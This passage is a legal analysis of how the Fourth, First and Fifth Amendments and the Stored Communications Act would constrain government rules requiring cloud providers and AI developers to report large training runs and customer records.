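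Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Alito's discussion of the precedents but wrote separately that she had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter*. She dissented because Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his movements in public. So at least six current justices accept that some company-held records deserve protection, but disagree about why.

### Which cloud records are protected

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), the most direct analysis of compute records, came out before *Chatrie*. It argued that the Fourth Amendment probably doesn't protect usage metrics, such as how much computing a customer bought, but does protect the encrypted content that customers store. *Chatrie* strengthens the conclusion about stored content. The conclusion about usage metrics now needs to be assessed separately for different kinds of records, because Lu counts "usage logs" as usage data, and these could be anything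 from a monthly total to a second-by-second record of every machine.

The table shows how strong an American customer's own claim would probably be. The provider may have separate objections.

| Record | Strength of the customer's claim | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses and payment details | Very weak | High |
| Login times and IP addresses | Weak, but stronger for an individual than for a company | Moderate |
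| Total accelerator-hours | Very weak | High |
| Detailed job logs and network telemetry | Depends on how much they reveal | Low |
| Training data, code and model weights | Strong | High |

**Identity and payment data.** The government has a simple case here under *Miller*, which courts have applied to modern purchases. In *United States v. Whipple* (2024), police subpoenaed Walmart about a purchase linked to a robbery. According to Justia's summary, the Sixth Circuit held that the customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in that purchase or in his subscriber information because he had actively disclosed both. The First Circuit reached the same result in *Harper*, which concerned Coinbase customers.

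The best reply comes from Alito and Gorsuch, who didn't join Kagan's opinion. Alito observed that bank cards are arguably as indispensable as phones, and that payment records can show which doctors a person sees and which churches the person gives to. Gorsuch asked why a bank customer has "truly shared" his records if Chatrie hadn't. Kagan's opinion doesn't answer either point very well. But a customer would have to win this argument at the Supreme Court, and a cloud account isn't a good case for it because it shows only payments to one company, not the customer's finances as a whole.

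The legal status of login records is less certain. The access logs that Commerce proposed in 2024 would have included IP addresses, which Google also used as one of its sources for Location History. Lu notes that several federal appeals courts have found no reasonable expectation of privacy in an IP address. One of them, the Seventh Circuit, distinguished IP addresses from phone-tower logs partly because an internet user has to do something to create the record, but that distinction is much weaker after *Chatrie*.

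The government can still argue that an IP address is far less precise than Location History and that *Carpenter* didn't reach records that reveal location only incidentally. Those arguments should be enough for a single login. Two years of one engineer's logins from home, hotels and a hospital would be a harder case, and the engineer would have a better claim than the employer.

**Total accelerator-hours.** An accelerator-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. Suppose each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and averages 40 percent of that speed. A training run of 10^26 operations would then take about 69 million accelerator-hours, or a little over three months on 30,000 chips. The total shows that the customer used a very large amount of computing, but not whether it trained one model or a hundred, or what data went into them.

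A cloud provider produces this figure by metering its own chips for billing, much as the phone company in *Smith* handled the numbers its customers dialed. That distinguishes it from the heat reading in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), which a customer could cite as a comparison. In *Kyllo*, officers used a special device, a thermal imager, to measure a private home from outside, and the Court called this a search even though the device picked up only crude differences in temperature. *Chatrie* doesn't change that distinction, so Lu's conclusion still looks right for totals.

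**Job logs and network telemetry.** A job log lists the tasks a customer runs, with each one's start time, the number of chips it used and any failures. Network telemetry continuously measures traffic between machines. The provider may need these records to find faults and plan capacity, and a company's computing schedule doesn't reveal anyone's religion or illnesses. Courts have also refused to protect more revealing records. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, cites *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches.

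The customer can answer that the Court protected cell tower logs even though wireless carriers also had business reasons for keeping them. Machines create job logs automatically, the provider keeps them on every customer, and officials could use them to reconstruct months of activity. Developers also consult the logs to see why a run failed, so they are a little like the journal in *Chatrie*. *Kurtz* came before *Chatrie*, and another court might well rule differently now.

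Some of the text in a log is content in the ordinary sense. If an engineer names a job "patient-records-finetune", or an error message quotes a line of training data, the log contains the customer's own words. A court should treat those words as it would if they appeared in a stored document. Providers could usually remove them before handing over a log.

Measurements can also support inferences about content. Chips training a large model together typically exchange results at regular intervals, whereas a model answering users' questions works as requests arrive. With detailed traffic data, an official might tell the two apart and perhaps estimate the model's size without opening a file. The customer wouldn't have to prove that such data is content, because the Court protected cell-tower logs for what they revealed, even though they contained no conversations.

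Solove reads *Chatrie* as protecting data if the data is sensitive, the surveillance method is intrusive, or the volume is large, so months of telemetry might qualify on volume alone. That reading is probably broader than the opinion, because Kagan relied on the revealing nature of location data together with the lack of real sharing. A court would probably allow officials to obtain an ordinary log of one customer's large jobs without a warrant. The outcome for continuous telemetry is much harder to predict, especially if an expert testifies that it reveals a model's design. If regulators need only the size of a run, they should collect the total rather than the telemetry.

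**Training data, code and model weights.** Customers have their strongest claim to the things they store. A developer's code is a document, its training data is a collection of files, and the developer reasonably regards the weights it has paid to produce as its own. Kagan's comparison applies almost literally to the code and training data. Even Kerr (2026), a leading scholar who supported the government, wrote in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae* that people have Fourth Amendment rights in their online "virtual private lockers", though he thought Chatrie lacked enough control over his location records to benefit.

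The government could reply that Kagan was talking about people's phones, whereas an AI company rents industrial equipment and can claim less privacy than an individual. It could add that the company had a real choice because it could have bought its own servers. These arguments would slightly reduce the protection, but they would hardly justify letting officials copy a company's unpublished model from a rented server without a warrant. Businesses had rights in their papers long before cloud computing. The usual exceptions for consent and emergencies would still apply.

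An agency can often get the same documents without a warrant by subpoenaing the developer itself. The subpoena need only meet the lenient *Morton Salt* test, because the developer would know about the demand and could contest it.

### Contracts as evidence of ownership

Cloud contracts help customers most with the records that already have the best protection. According to Lu, Amazon says that customers keep control of the content they upload, and Microsoft denies its staff access to customer data by default. Under Gorsuch's theory, terms like these are good evidence that stored files are the customer's effects. They are much weaker evidence for billing records, because a customer can delete a training dataset but can't edit the provider's invoice, and Gorsuch relied on that kind of control.

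A general promise of privacy isn't enough either. The ABA Banking Journal notes that Coinbase had promised to protect James Harper's financial privacy, but the IRS still got his records. A developer that wants a property claim to its job logs should negotiate specific rights to export them, delete them and exclude others from them. Even then, it would have the clear support of only one justice, though Kagan said that property law can influence what people reasonably expect to keep private.

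A customer-records rule could weaken that claim. If the law makes a provider keep a log for two years, the customer no longer has a right to delete it. The customer would have a fair argument that the government can't defeat a property right by first forbidding people to exercise it. Courts seem unlikely to settle this question soon.

Contract terms can also count against the customer. Lu describes a split among lower courts over terms that let a provider look at stored files. In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a federal trial court in California held that a man had consented to Microsoft's scan of his OneDrive folders by accepting the company's terms. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit held that an internet company's right to access emails didn't end its customers' expectation of privacy in them.

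*Chatrie* supports the *Warshak* approach. Chatrie won even though, as Alito pointed out, Google had told its users it could share location information with law enforcement. But Kagan stressed how little the phone prompt explained. A large AI developer has lawyers who read its cloud contract closely, so it would find it harder to deny that it had agreed to a clear disclosure clause.

### What encryption changes

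Lu's argument for protecting content relies heavily on encryption. Amazon, Microsoft and Google let customers hold their own keys and offer confidential computing, which processes data inside isolated hardware that the provider can't see into. Lu compares this to locking a briefcase. Kerr argued in a 2001 article that encryption can't create a Fourth Amendment right, because it resembles writing in code or in a foreign language. He said the amendment had never protected people against someone working out what their words meant. His critics answer that a key is different because it keeps other people out.

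This dispute matters less after *Chatrie*. Google could read Location History, and the Court protected it anyway, so a customer shouldn't lose its privacy claim in stored files just because it left them unencrypted. Encryption is still useful evidence, since it's hard to argue that a customer shared its data with a provider that can't read it.

In July 2025 Google began storing Location History on users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. Similarly, a cloud provider without the keys to a customer's encrypted data can't hand it over in readable form. But encrypting a training run doesn't hide the number of chips it used or how long they ran, which are the figures a compute rule would mostly require.

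### Asking about every large customer at once

The Supreme Court didn't decide whether the geofence warrant was valid. It sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to consider whether each of the three steps had probable cause and a specific enough description. The Fourth Circuit can also reconsider whether the officers' good-faith reliance on the warrant allows prosecutors to use the evidence.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sotomayor, would have gone further. She thought at least the second and third steps were unlawful, because the warrant let officers choose whom to investigate more closely but gave them no criteria. The officers had first asked for more data on all 19 users and shortened the list only because Google insisted.

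An official looking for unreported training runs might proceed in much the same way, first asking a provider for an anonymous list of everyone who used more than 10,000 chips together last month, then for details, then for names. If the provider can answer from billing totals, its customers probably can't object under the Fourth Amendment. If it has to go through protected logs or stored files, officials would need to justify searching every customer, and it isn't clear that any warrant could do that.

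Lower courts have been skeptical of such warrants for phones. Cushing (2026), in *Another Federal Judge Says Cell Tower Dumps Are Unconstitutional*, reported in August that a federal judge in Mississippi had upheld a magistrate judge's refusal to approve warrants for "tower dumps", which list every phone that connected to a particular tower. The FBI had applied four times. The dispute followed a 2024 Fifth Circuit decision against geofence warrants. Because the case concerned location data, it offers only indirect guidance on business or cloud records.

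A compute rule could avoid much of this risk by limiting the first request to totals and stating in advance what would justify asking for more. For example, officials might get a customer's name only if its total passed the reporting threshold and no report had arrived. They would then need a warrant before opening anything the customer had stored.

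## Checking what the rule makes the company do

If officials need a warrant to open what a customer stores in the cloud, they may prefer to have the provider search it on their behalf. A compute rule can require a company to do much more than report a number. The company might have to monitor its customers, which raises a Fourth Amendment problem, or judge whether a model is dangerous, which raises a First Amendment problem. A developer that has to report on itself may also wonder whether it can refuse under the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves.

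### When a provider's search counts as the government's

A private company's search falls under the Fourth Amendment only if the company acts as the government's agent. Most of the recent law on when that happens comes from cases about child sexual abuse material. A federal statute requires online services that have actual knowledge of such material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit that passes the reports to the police. The statute doesn't require anyone to search for the material, but companies do so anyway. Google sent 547,875 reports in 2020, according to the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. Stephen Johnson* (2026).

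Google does most of this searching by computer. An employee views an illegal image once, and software then calculates its hash, a short string of characters that identifies the file based on its data. Google checks the hashes of users' uploads against its list of hashes of known illegal images.

In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. William Miller* (2020), which is unrelated to the 1976 bank case, a Gmail user argued unsuccessfully that this made Google a government agent. Lu explains that the Sixth Circuit treats a company as a government agent if the company performed a public function, the government compelled the search, or the two cooperated. Federal law compelled Google to report what it found, but not to run the comparison.

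Some other appeals courts ask whether the government knew of and went along with the search, and whether the company meant to help the government or serve its own ends. Companies have passed this kind of test easily. In *United States v. Bebris* (2021), the Seventh Circuit accepted Facebook's bare statement that it had a business purpose for monitoring its platform.

In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required railroads to test crews for drugs and alcohol after serious accidents and permitted tests in some other situations. The Court treated even the permitted tests as government searches, because regulators had removed the legal obstacles to testing, made clear that they wanted it and claimed a right to see the results. It then upheld the tests as reasonable without a warrant. A regulator's encouragement can therefore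 be enough for the Fourth Amendment to apply to a company's search, although the search may still be lawful.

An organization that receives reports can also count as part of the government. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email. AOL sent the whole email to the National Center, where an analyst opened all four. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the Tenth Circuit, held that the center was a governmental entity or at least a government agent, partly because federal statutes gave it special duties and powers, and that the analyst had searched further than AOL. If Commerce told cloud companies to send their reports to an industry body, a court might well treat that body as the government.

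### Files that no employee has opened

When a company has searched purely for its own reasons, officials can repeat its search without a warrant, but they need one to search further. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged package, found bags of white powder and called a federal drug agent. The agent could look inside without a warrant because it was virtually certain he would learn nothing new. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), a private party received boxes of film by mistake and read the explicit labels. FBI agents needed a warrant to project the films because nobody had watched them.

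Appeals courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open a file that software has matched but no employee has opened. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits let police open the file without a warrant if its hash exactly matches that of a file an employee once viewed. The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits require a warrant.

In *United States v. Brillhart* (July 2026), the Eleventh Circuit reasoned that a hash isn't a label like the ones in *Walter*, because software calculates it from the ones and zeros that make up the image. The court cited an estimate that two different files have about one chance in nine quintillion of sharing a hash. A computer comparing hashes is therefore less likely to make a mistake than a person comparing pictures.

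In the Fourth Circuit's *United States of America v. Nico Aaron Lowers* (2026), Google had matched 156 files in a storage account, and its employees had opened 31 of them. A detective then opened at least three of the others. The court compared a digital file to a sealed envelope and held that she needed a warrant to open them. Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so the employees' earlier look at somebody else's copy of the images couldn't end Lowers's privacy in his own files. The government also offered no evidence that Google's software was accurate. The Ninth Circuit had reasoned similarly in *United States v. Luke Wilson* (2021), as had the Second Circuit in *United States v. Maher* (2024).

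The Eleventh Circuit's account of the technology is persuasive for exact matches, but it would give the government little support for opening AI workloads. Suppose a cloud provider's software flags a training job as likely to produce a hacking tool. The flag is a prediction about a new model, not a match with a file that someone has already examined. An official who opened the customer's code to check would learn much that the provider hadn't known, so even the courts that accept hash matches would probably require a warrant. In *Johnson*, the D.C. Circuit considered software that also flags slightly altered videos. It knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match as a private search, and it declined to do so.

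Lowers's and Johnson's convictions both stood because the courts found other reasons to admit the evidence. Those reasons concern criminal trials, so they wouldn't help the government if a cloud customer sued in advance to stop a program of searches.

The government might argue instead that customers agree to searches when they accept a provider's terms. The Fourth Circuit rejected this argument in *Lowers*, comparing the user to a hotel guest who expects housekeeping to come in but not the police. The Seventh Circuit accepted it two months later. In October, the defendant in the Seventh Circuit case asked the Supreme Court to decide whether that ruling can stand after *Chatrie* (*Adam Blocker v. United States of America*, 2026).

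### Metering chips and inspecting workloads

A provider that meters its customers' usage for billing doesn't conduct a government search just because it has to report the totals. Lu concludes that Commerce's 2024 cloud proposal wouldn't have made providers government agents either, because it would have required them to report training runs they knew about, not to look for others.

It also matters whether the Fourth Amendment protects what the provider is examining. Customers have only a very weak claim to usage totals under the 1976 *Miller* decision, so the government could probably order a provider that didn't meter them to start.

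An order to inspect workloads would be much harder to defend. The provider would have to read code or training data, in which customers have a strong privacy claim, and would be doing so at the government's direction. According to Lu, the leading providers give no public sign that they examine the details of the models their customers train. Their policies ban harmful uses, and a provider could cite those policies as its own reason for looking. But if it had never read training data to enforce them, a court would be unlikely to believe that it started for business reasons just when a federal rule took effect.

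The government could still argue, as in *Skinner*, that the inspections were reasonable without a warrant. But the railroad workers in that case had chosen a heavily regulated industry, and the required tests followed particular accidents. Reading every cloud customer's files in case a customer is building something dangerous is a far broader search.

A rule can also push providers to inspect workloads without ordering them to. If a provider scanned workloads to earn the anti-abuse exemption in Commerce's 2024 proposal, its customers could cite *Skinner*. A rule that punished providers for not knowing what they should have known would create similar pressure, which is a good reason to copy the "actual knowledge" condition from the child-protection statute.

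### Reporting a number and predicting a danger

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to a law that dictates what someone has to say. Few laws survive this test, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

Courts are more lenient about rules that require businesses to state facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that they might still owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, the government can compel a commercial disclosure if it is purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably related to a substantial government interest, and not unduly burdensome.

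Lu thinks a report of a customer's identity, the date of a training run and the amount of compute it used would easily meet this standard. Providers collect most of this information anyway, and nobody seriously disputes what it means.

Commerce's 2024 proposal would also have required cloud providers to make a judgment. It covered large models that could "aid or automate aspects of malicious cyber-enabled activity", such as denial-of-service attacks, social engineering (tricking people into giving up access) and the generation of misinformation. Commerce did not specify how to decide whether a model had these capabilities. A provider would have had to predict the capabilities of an unfinished model, perhaps without being able to read the encrypted data that went into it. Two competent engineers could easily disagree, so Lu doubts that the answer would count as purely factual.

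The Ninth Circuit's 2024 decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* strengthens that doubt. The owner of the social network X had challenged a California law that required large platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain that the court applied strict scrutiny because the reports made companies address "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". The court suggested that California could still require companies to disclose their existing moderation policies. Commerce's examples of malicious activity included misinformation, which was one of the topics the court called fraught.

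Requiring a company to state a judgment can cause legal problems even when the subject isn't political. The Ninth Circuit let Berkeley, California, require phone sellers to tell buyers about federal radiation guidelines, but it rejected a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk. Experts disagree at least as much about which AI models would give hackers significant help.

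California has had more success with AB 2013, a law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's xAI asked a federal trial court to block it, but Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare AI products. Because he thought the case was too far from misleading advertising, the original subject of *Zauderer*, he applied a stricter test from *Central Hudson* (1980), which considers whether a law goes further than necessary. He also warned that xAI might eventually win. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18. It had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

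Bernal's reasoning fits a confidential compute report poorly. A report that only Commerce reads doesn't help anyone choose a product, so a court might not treat it as commercial speech. The government's stronger argument is that giving facts to an agency isn't the kind of speech these cases protect. Otherwise, every tax form would raise a First Amendment question. In *United States v. Sindel* (1995), a lawyer refused to name clients on the federal form for reporting cash payments above $10,000. The Eighth Circuit rejected his compelled-speech argument because he only had to give the government information, not spread a message he disagreed with.

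Keeping reports confidential, however, won't protect a rule that demands a company's opinions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California requirement that online services assess how their products might expose children to harmful content, even though the state would have kept the assessments confidential.

A more recent ruling on California's climate laws also distinguished between reports, roughly by whether a company can measure the information or has to estimate it. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reported that the Ninth Circuit let the state require figures for companies' own emissions and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

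The same distinction applies to a developer's safety tests. Commerce could ask which tests the developer ran and how the model scored, since those are facts even if the results are alarming. It would have a weaker legal case for making the developer declare how likely the model was to help an attacker.

Making a provider decrypt its customers' data would also raise the objection that the government is compelling speech. Apple made this argument in 2016, after the FBI obtained an order for it to write software that would bypass the security on a gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way before the courts ruled on that argument. Lu argues that forcing a cloud company to build a way around its own encryption would similarly make it contradict its promises to customers. Courts have protected some software as expression, but many distinguish it from code that merely performs a function,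 and they could treat a decryption tool as either. The provider may have a better argument in the burden of rebuilding a secure system.

### Reporting on oneself

Under the Fifth Amendment, nobody can be "compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself". This privilege covers answers on government forms as well as courtroom testimony, if the answers would create a real risk of prosecution.

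James Marchetti was a professional gambler in Connecticut, where gambling was a crime. Federal law required gamblers to pay a special tax and register with the tax authorities, which shared the registrations with prosecutors. In *Marchetti v. United States* (1968), the Supreme Court held that the government couldn't punish him for failing to register once he had claimed the privilege against self-incrimination. The Court decided two similar cases the same day: *Grosso v. United States*, about tax payments by gamblers, and *Haynes v. United States*, about a man who hadn't registered a sawed-off shotgun. The gun registration requirement applied mostly to people who had already broken other gun laws, so registering usually meant admitting to a crime.

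Training a model with 10^26 operations is legal, so a rule that requires companies to report it doesn't single out suspected criminals. The rule is closer to the law in *California v. Byers* (1971), which required drivers to stop and give their names after an accident. The Supreme Court upheld that law partly because it applied to drivers in general and most accidents involve no crime.

A more targeted compute rule could have the same problem as the shotgun register, for example if Commerce created a form only for companies that had supplied chips without the export license required since November 2026. Asking every supplier above a certain size who its customers are would avoid that problem.

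The government can also rely on an exception to the privilege against self-incrimination for records that the law requires a business to keep. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), officials enforcing wartime price controls demanded a fruit wholesaler's sales records, and the Court held that the privilege didn't protect them. In *Grosso*, the Court later set out three conditions for this exception: the purpose of the rule is essentially regulatory, the business customarily keeps records of that kind, and the records have "public aspects". A provider's usage totals probably meet the first two conditions, but the third is vague enough to be disputed. The exception applies less clearly to a developer's answers to a new questionnaire, since the developer wouldn't normally have written them down.

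The bank customers in *California Bankers* also claimed the privilege. The Supreme Court found their challenge to the reports premature because they hadn't shown that they would have to disclose a transaction or that the disclosure would incriminate them. The case therefore doesn't settle how the privilege would apply to an individual with a real reason to fear a compulsory financial report, let alone a compute report.

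For AI developers this uncertainty hardly matters, because corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination. The Supreme Court applied this rule strictly in *Braswell v. United States* (1988). Randy Braswell, the president and only shareholder of two companies, argued that handing over their books would incriminate him personally. The Court ruled five to four that he held the books on the companies' behalf and had to produce them, although prosecutors couldn't tell the jury that he had produced them.

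A threshold report may require new answers as well as existing documents, and employees keep their own privilege against self-incrimination when officials question them. An engineer who had helped evade export controls could refuse to fill in the form. But under *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the company would then have to appoint someone who could answer without incriminating themselves.

An individual who trained a model without forming a company could claim the privilege directly. That is unlikely at 10^26 operations, because the 69 million accelerator-hours in the earlier example would cost about $140 million at $2 per hour.

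Individuals do appear in standing customer records, which may have no size threshold, but the privilege against self-incrimination doesn't help them there. It stops the government from forcing people to give evidence against themselves, but the government can still get that evidence from someone else. In *Couch v. United States* (1973), a restaurant owner couldn't use the privilege to stop the tax authorities from demanding that her accountant hand over business records she had given him. A cloud customer is in the same position when officials demand the provider's file. She might have a better argument against a form that the rule made her complete herself, but only if an honest answer could incriminate her.

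### Wording the duty

A drafter could keep a threshold report clear of these objections with wording like this:

- A developer must report the number of operations it has used to train a model once that number exceeds 10^26.
- A compute provider must report a customer's total usage once its billing records show more than 10^26 operations within 12 months.
- The report must contain only identities, dates and amounts that the company already records. No company has to assess what a model can do or how anyone might use it.
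- Nothing in this rule requires a provider to monitor, inspect or decrypt a customer's data or workloads, and no exemption or penalty may depend on whether it does.
- An individual may decline to give a personally incriminating answer. The company must then answer through someone else.

The provider's duty depends on a customer's total usage because billing records can't show whether the customer was training one large model. The duty would therefore also cover customers who use that much compute to run finished models, and Commerce would have to ask them whether they were training a model or running one. Customers can answer that factual question without the provider opening any files.

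The fourth item goes further than the child-protection statute, which removes only the duty to search. After *Skinner*, a drafter should remove the incentives to search too. A provider could still investigate abuse for its own reasons and report any crime it found.

This wording wouldn't cover a dangerous model trained with less compute, and Commerce wouldn't learn whether a reported model could help hackers. Commerce could ask for the results of tests the developer had already run and have its own experts interpret them.

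## Fitting the demand to the Stored Communications Act

A compute reporting rule can satisfy the Fourth Amendment and still violate the Stored Communications Act. The act bars cloud companies from giving the government information about their customers, with a few exceptions, and a report required by an agency isn't one of them. The act covers ordinary account records and foreign customers, which the Fourth Amendment largely doesn't protect.

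The act affects a cloud provider that has to report on a customer, and it controls how officials get the files that a KYC rule makes providers keep. It doesn't affect a developer that reports its own training runs, because the developer isn't disclosing a customer's records.

### Which cloud companies the act covers

The act regulates two kinds of service. An "electronic communication service", such as email, lets people send and receive messages. A "remote computing service", according to the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, is "the provision to the public of computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system. In 1986, the providers were mostly firms that stored hospitals' files or processed other companies' data on large central computers. Renting out AI chips also fits the definition.

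Salgado and Litt (2024) pointed out in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* that Commerce's 2024 definition of a cloud provider closely matched the one in the act. Richard Salgado had run Google's dealings with law enforcement, and Robert Litt had been the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence.

The words "to the public" leave some doubt about whether the Act covers companies that provide computing to the largest AI customers. In *Andersen Consulting v. UOP* (1998), a federal court in Illinois held that a company didn't serve the public when it let an outside consulting firm use its internal email system. By analogy, a company that builds a data center for one AI developer and offers computing to nobody else could argue that it isn't a remote computing service. A large cloud company that reserves a cluster for one customer would find this harder to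 argue, because it sells computing to anyone who can pay. A landlord that supplies only space, power and cooling for a developer's own chips probably provides neither storage nor processing.

If the operator isn't a remote computing service, Commerce could probably require it to report on its customer without violating the act. The biggest training runs are therefore the most likely to fall outside the act, while the act protects a student who rents one server from a public cloud. A court might try to avoid this result by reading "to the public" broadly, but the phrase has to exclude some services.

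The Stored Communications Act can protect foreign customers who have trouble claiming Fourth Amendment protection. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that the Act protected an Indian citizen whose emails Microsoft stored in the United States. Congress seems to have assumed that the Act covered foreigners when, in 2018, it gave providers a special way to contest demands for the communications of customers who aren't US persons and live abroad.

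### The ban and its seven exceptions

Section 2702 of the act forbids a provider to "knowingly divulge a record or other information pertaining to a subscriber" or customer to any governmental entity, which includes every federal and state agency, Commerce among them. The ban applies even if the provider wants to help. In the 1970s some banks let FBI agents look through customers' records without a summons, but a cloud company that did so today would normally be breaking the law.

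The table goes through the exceptions for customer records in FindLaw's text of section 2702.

| A provider may disclose records | Would this cover a required report on a customer's training run? |
|---|---|
| Under the legal process in section 2703 | Only if officials first obtain that process |
| With the customer's lawful consent | Possibly |
| When necessary to provide the service or protect its own rights or property | No |
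| In an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury | Only in a rare case |
| To the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, with a required report | No |
| To anyone outside government | No |
| To certain foreign governments that have agreements with the United States | No |

The government might argue that filing a report protects a provider's property, because the provider would otherwise have to pay a fine. That reading would let any agency get around the ban by attaching a penalty to its demand. The exception makes more sense for a company that reports a customer for hacking it or paying with stolen cards.

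The emergency exception doesn't help much either. It requires the provider itself to believe in good faith that someone could die or suffer serious injury unless it discloses the information without delay. The cloud proposal relied on a national emergency that the President had declared, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit, explained that the act doesn't mean that kind of emergency (CDT, 2024). A typical training run wouldn't meet the requirement, though an attack in progress on a hospital might.

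The exception for child sexual abuse reports is the best evidence that Congress didn't intend to exempt other required reports. Amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Voluntary disclosure of customer communications or records* show that Congress added the ban on giving customer records to the government in 2001, and the exception for records sent with child-abuse reports in 2003. Companies already had a statutory duty to make those reports, so Congress wouldn't have needed the exception if a legal duty to report were enough to override the ban. Commerce's position would be even weaker, because the reporting duty it wanted to impose came from a proposed regulation.

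An agency might try to use the exception for disclosures outside government by having providers report to an industry body, which would pass the reports on. The exception's text seems to allow disclosure to a truly private body. But the Tenth Circuit treated the National Center as part of the government in *Ackerman*, and a court could well do the same with a body that Commerce had set up to receive the reports.

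### What officials need for each kind of record

Section 2703 restricts the government directly. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* lets a governmental entity require a provider to disclose customer records "only when" it uses a subpoena, court order or warrant, has consent, or relies on a narrow rule for telemarketing fraud.

A subpoena gets basic subscriber information:

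- the customer's name and address
- telephone connection records, or the times and lengths of sessions
- how long the customer has used the service, and which types of service
- a telephone number or other identifier, including a temporarily assigned network address
- the means and source of payment, including card and bank account numbers.

The subpoena can come from a grand jury, a trial court or an agency with statutory subpoena power. Commerce, for example, could use the subpoena power in the Defense Production Act if the President delegated it.

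Officials need at least a court order to get other records that aren't content. To obtain one, they must offer "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. A regulator who only wants to know how many large models companies are training has no such investigation, so no judge could issue the order.

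Willfully hiding a training run that a company had to report could be a crime, so Commerce's suspicion that a company had done this could be a basis for an order. But officials would need specific facts about the run, and they might want the provider's records because they don't have any. A public announcement of a new model, satellite pictures or a tip from an employee might supply those facts.

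Officials normally need a warrant to obtain stored content. The act, which predates that practice, still lets them obtain some content from a remote computing service without a warrant if they have a subpoena or court order and notify the customer first. After *Warshak* and *Chatrie*, an agency shouldn't rely on that option.

Besides messages, the act protects material that a customer sends to the provider for storage or processing, and anything created by processing that material. Model weights fit this description well because a computer produces them by processing the customer's training data. The protection applies only if the provider can't access the material for any purpose except storage and processing, so a developer could lose it by agreeing to contract terms that let a cloud company use its data to improve other products.

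The next table applies these rules to compute records. No court seems to have decided where most of them belong.

| Record | Legal process needed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, address, telephone number and payment method | Subpoena | High |
| Login times and IP addresses | Probably a subpoena | Moderate |
| Names, birth dates and ID numbers of the owners of a corporate customer | Probably a court order | Moderate |
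| Total accelerator-hours | Probably a court order | Low |
| Job logs and network telemetry, without the customer's own words | Court order | Moderate |
| Security practices, and the planned dates of a training run | Court order | Moderate |
| Code, training data and model weights | Warrant | High |

Login records look like basic subscriber information because the Stored Communications Act's list of such information includes session times and temporary network addresses. CDT nevertheless thinks the IP records in Commerce's proposal may need a court order. A provider could argue that the list lets officials identify the address behind an account, but not collect two years of records showing an engineer's movements between networks.

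When a provider's customer is a company, a subpoena reaches the company's name, because the company is "a subscriber to or customer of" the service. The passport numbers of the company's owners are other information about the customer, which a subpoena doesn't reach. If that reading is right, the details that a KYC rule adds to a provider's files would have more protection than the customer's name. A court could avoid this result by treating the owners as customers too, but shareholders don't ordinarily rent the servers their company uses.

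### Where accelerator-hours belong

The total number of accelerator-hours is the most important record for a compute rule and the hardest to classify under the Act. The government could argue that a training run is a session, that its length is a session duration and that a particular kind of AI chip is a type of service. If that argument succeeded, the government would need only a subpoena to get the total.

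The provider can answer that the Act's list doesn't cover how much of a service a customer used. Before 2001 the list included "telephone toll billing records", which might have supported a comparison with a cloud bill. Congress replaced that phrase with connection records and session times, and added the means and source of payment but not the amount.

The provider's reading is probably better, since totals are usage records and the list mostly covers identity, payment and connections. But officials might be able to calculate the total from records they can get with a subpoena. If session records showed 3,750 machines with eight chips each running for 96 days, the total would be about 69 million accelerator-hours, enough for the 10^26-operation run in the earlier example. Whether a subpoena is enough to learn the total could then depend on whether the provider logs each machine as a separate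 session, which is a poor way to decide how private the information is.

An agency should plan on needing a court order. If it gets the totals by subpoena and a court later rules that it needed an order, customers could sue. For a willful violation by the government, the act allows damages of at least $10,000, plus the costs of the lawsuit.

While officials look for facts, they can tell a provider to preserve the records it already has for 90 days, and renew the request for another 90, without a judge's approval. The provider discloses nothing until officials obtain the proper process.

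### Commerce's proposed report

The report in Commerce's 2024 cloud proposal would have mixed these kinds of records. The government could probably have obtained the foreign customer's identity and payment details with a subpoena, but it would probably have needed a court order for the expected amount of computing, the dates of the run and the customer's security practices. Commerce planned to collect all of this without any legal process.

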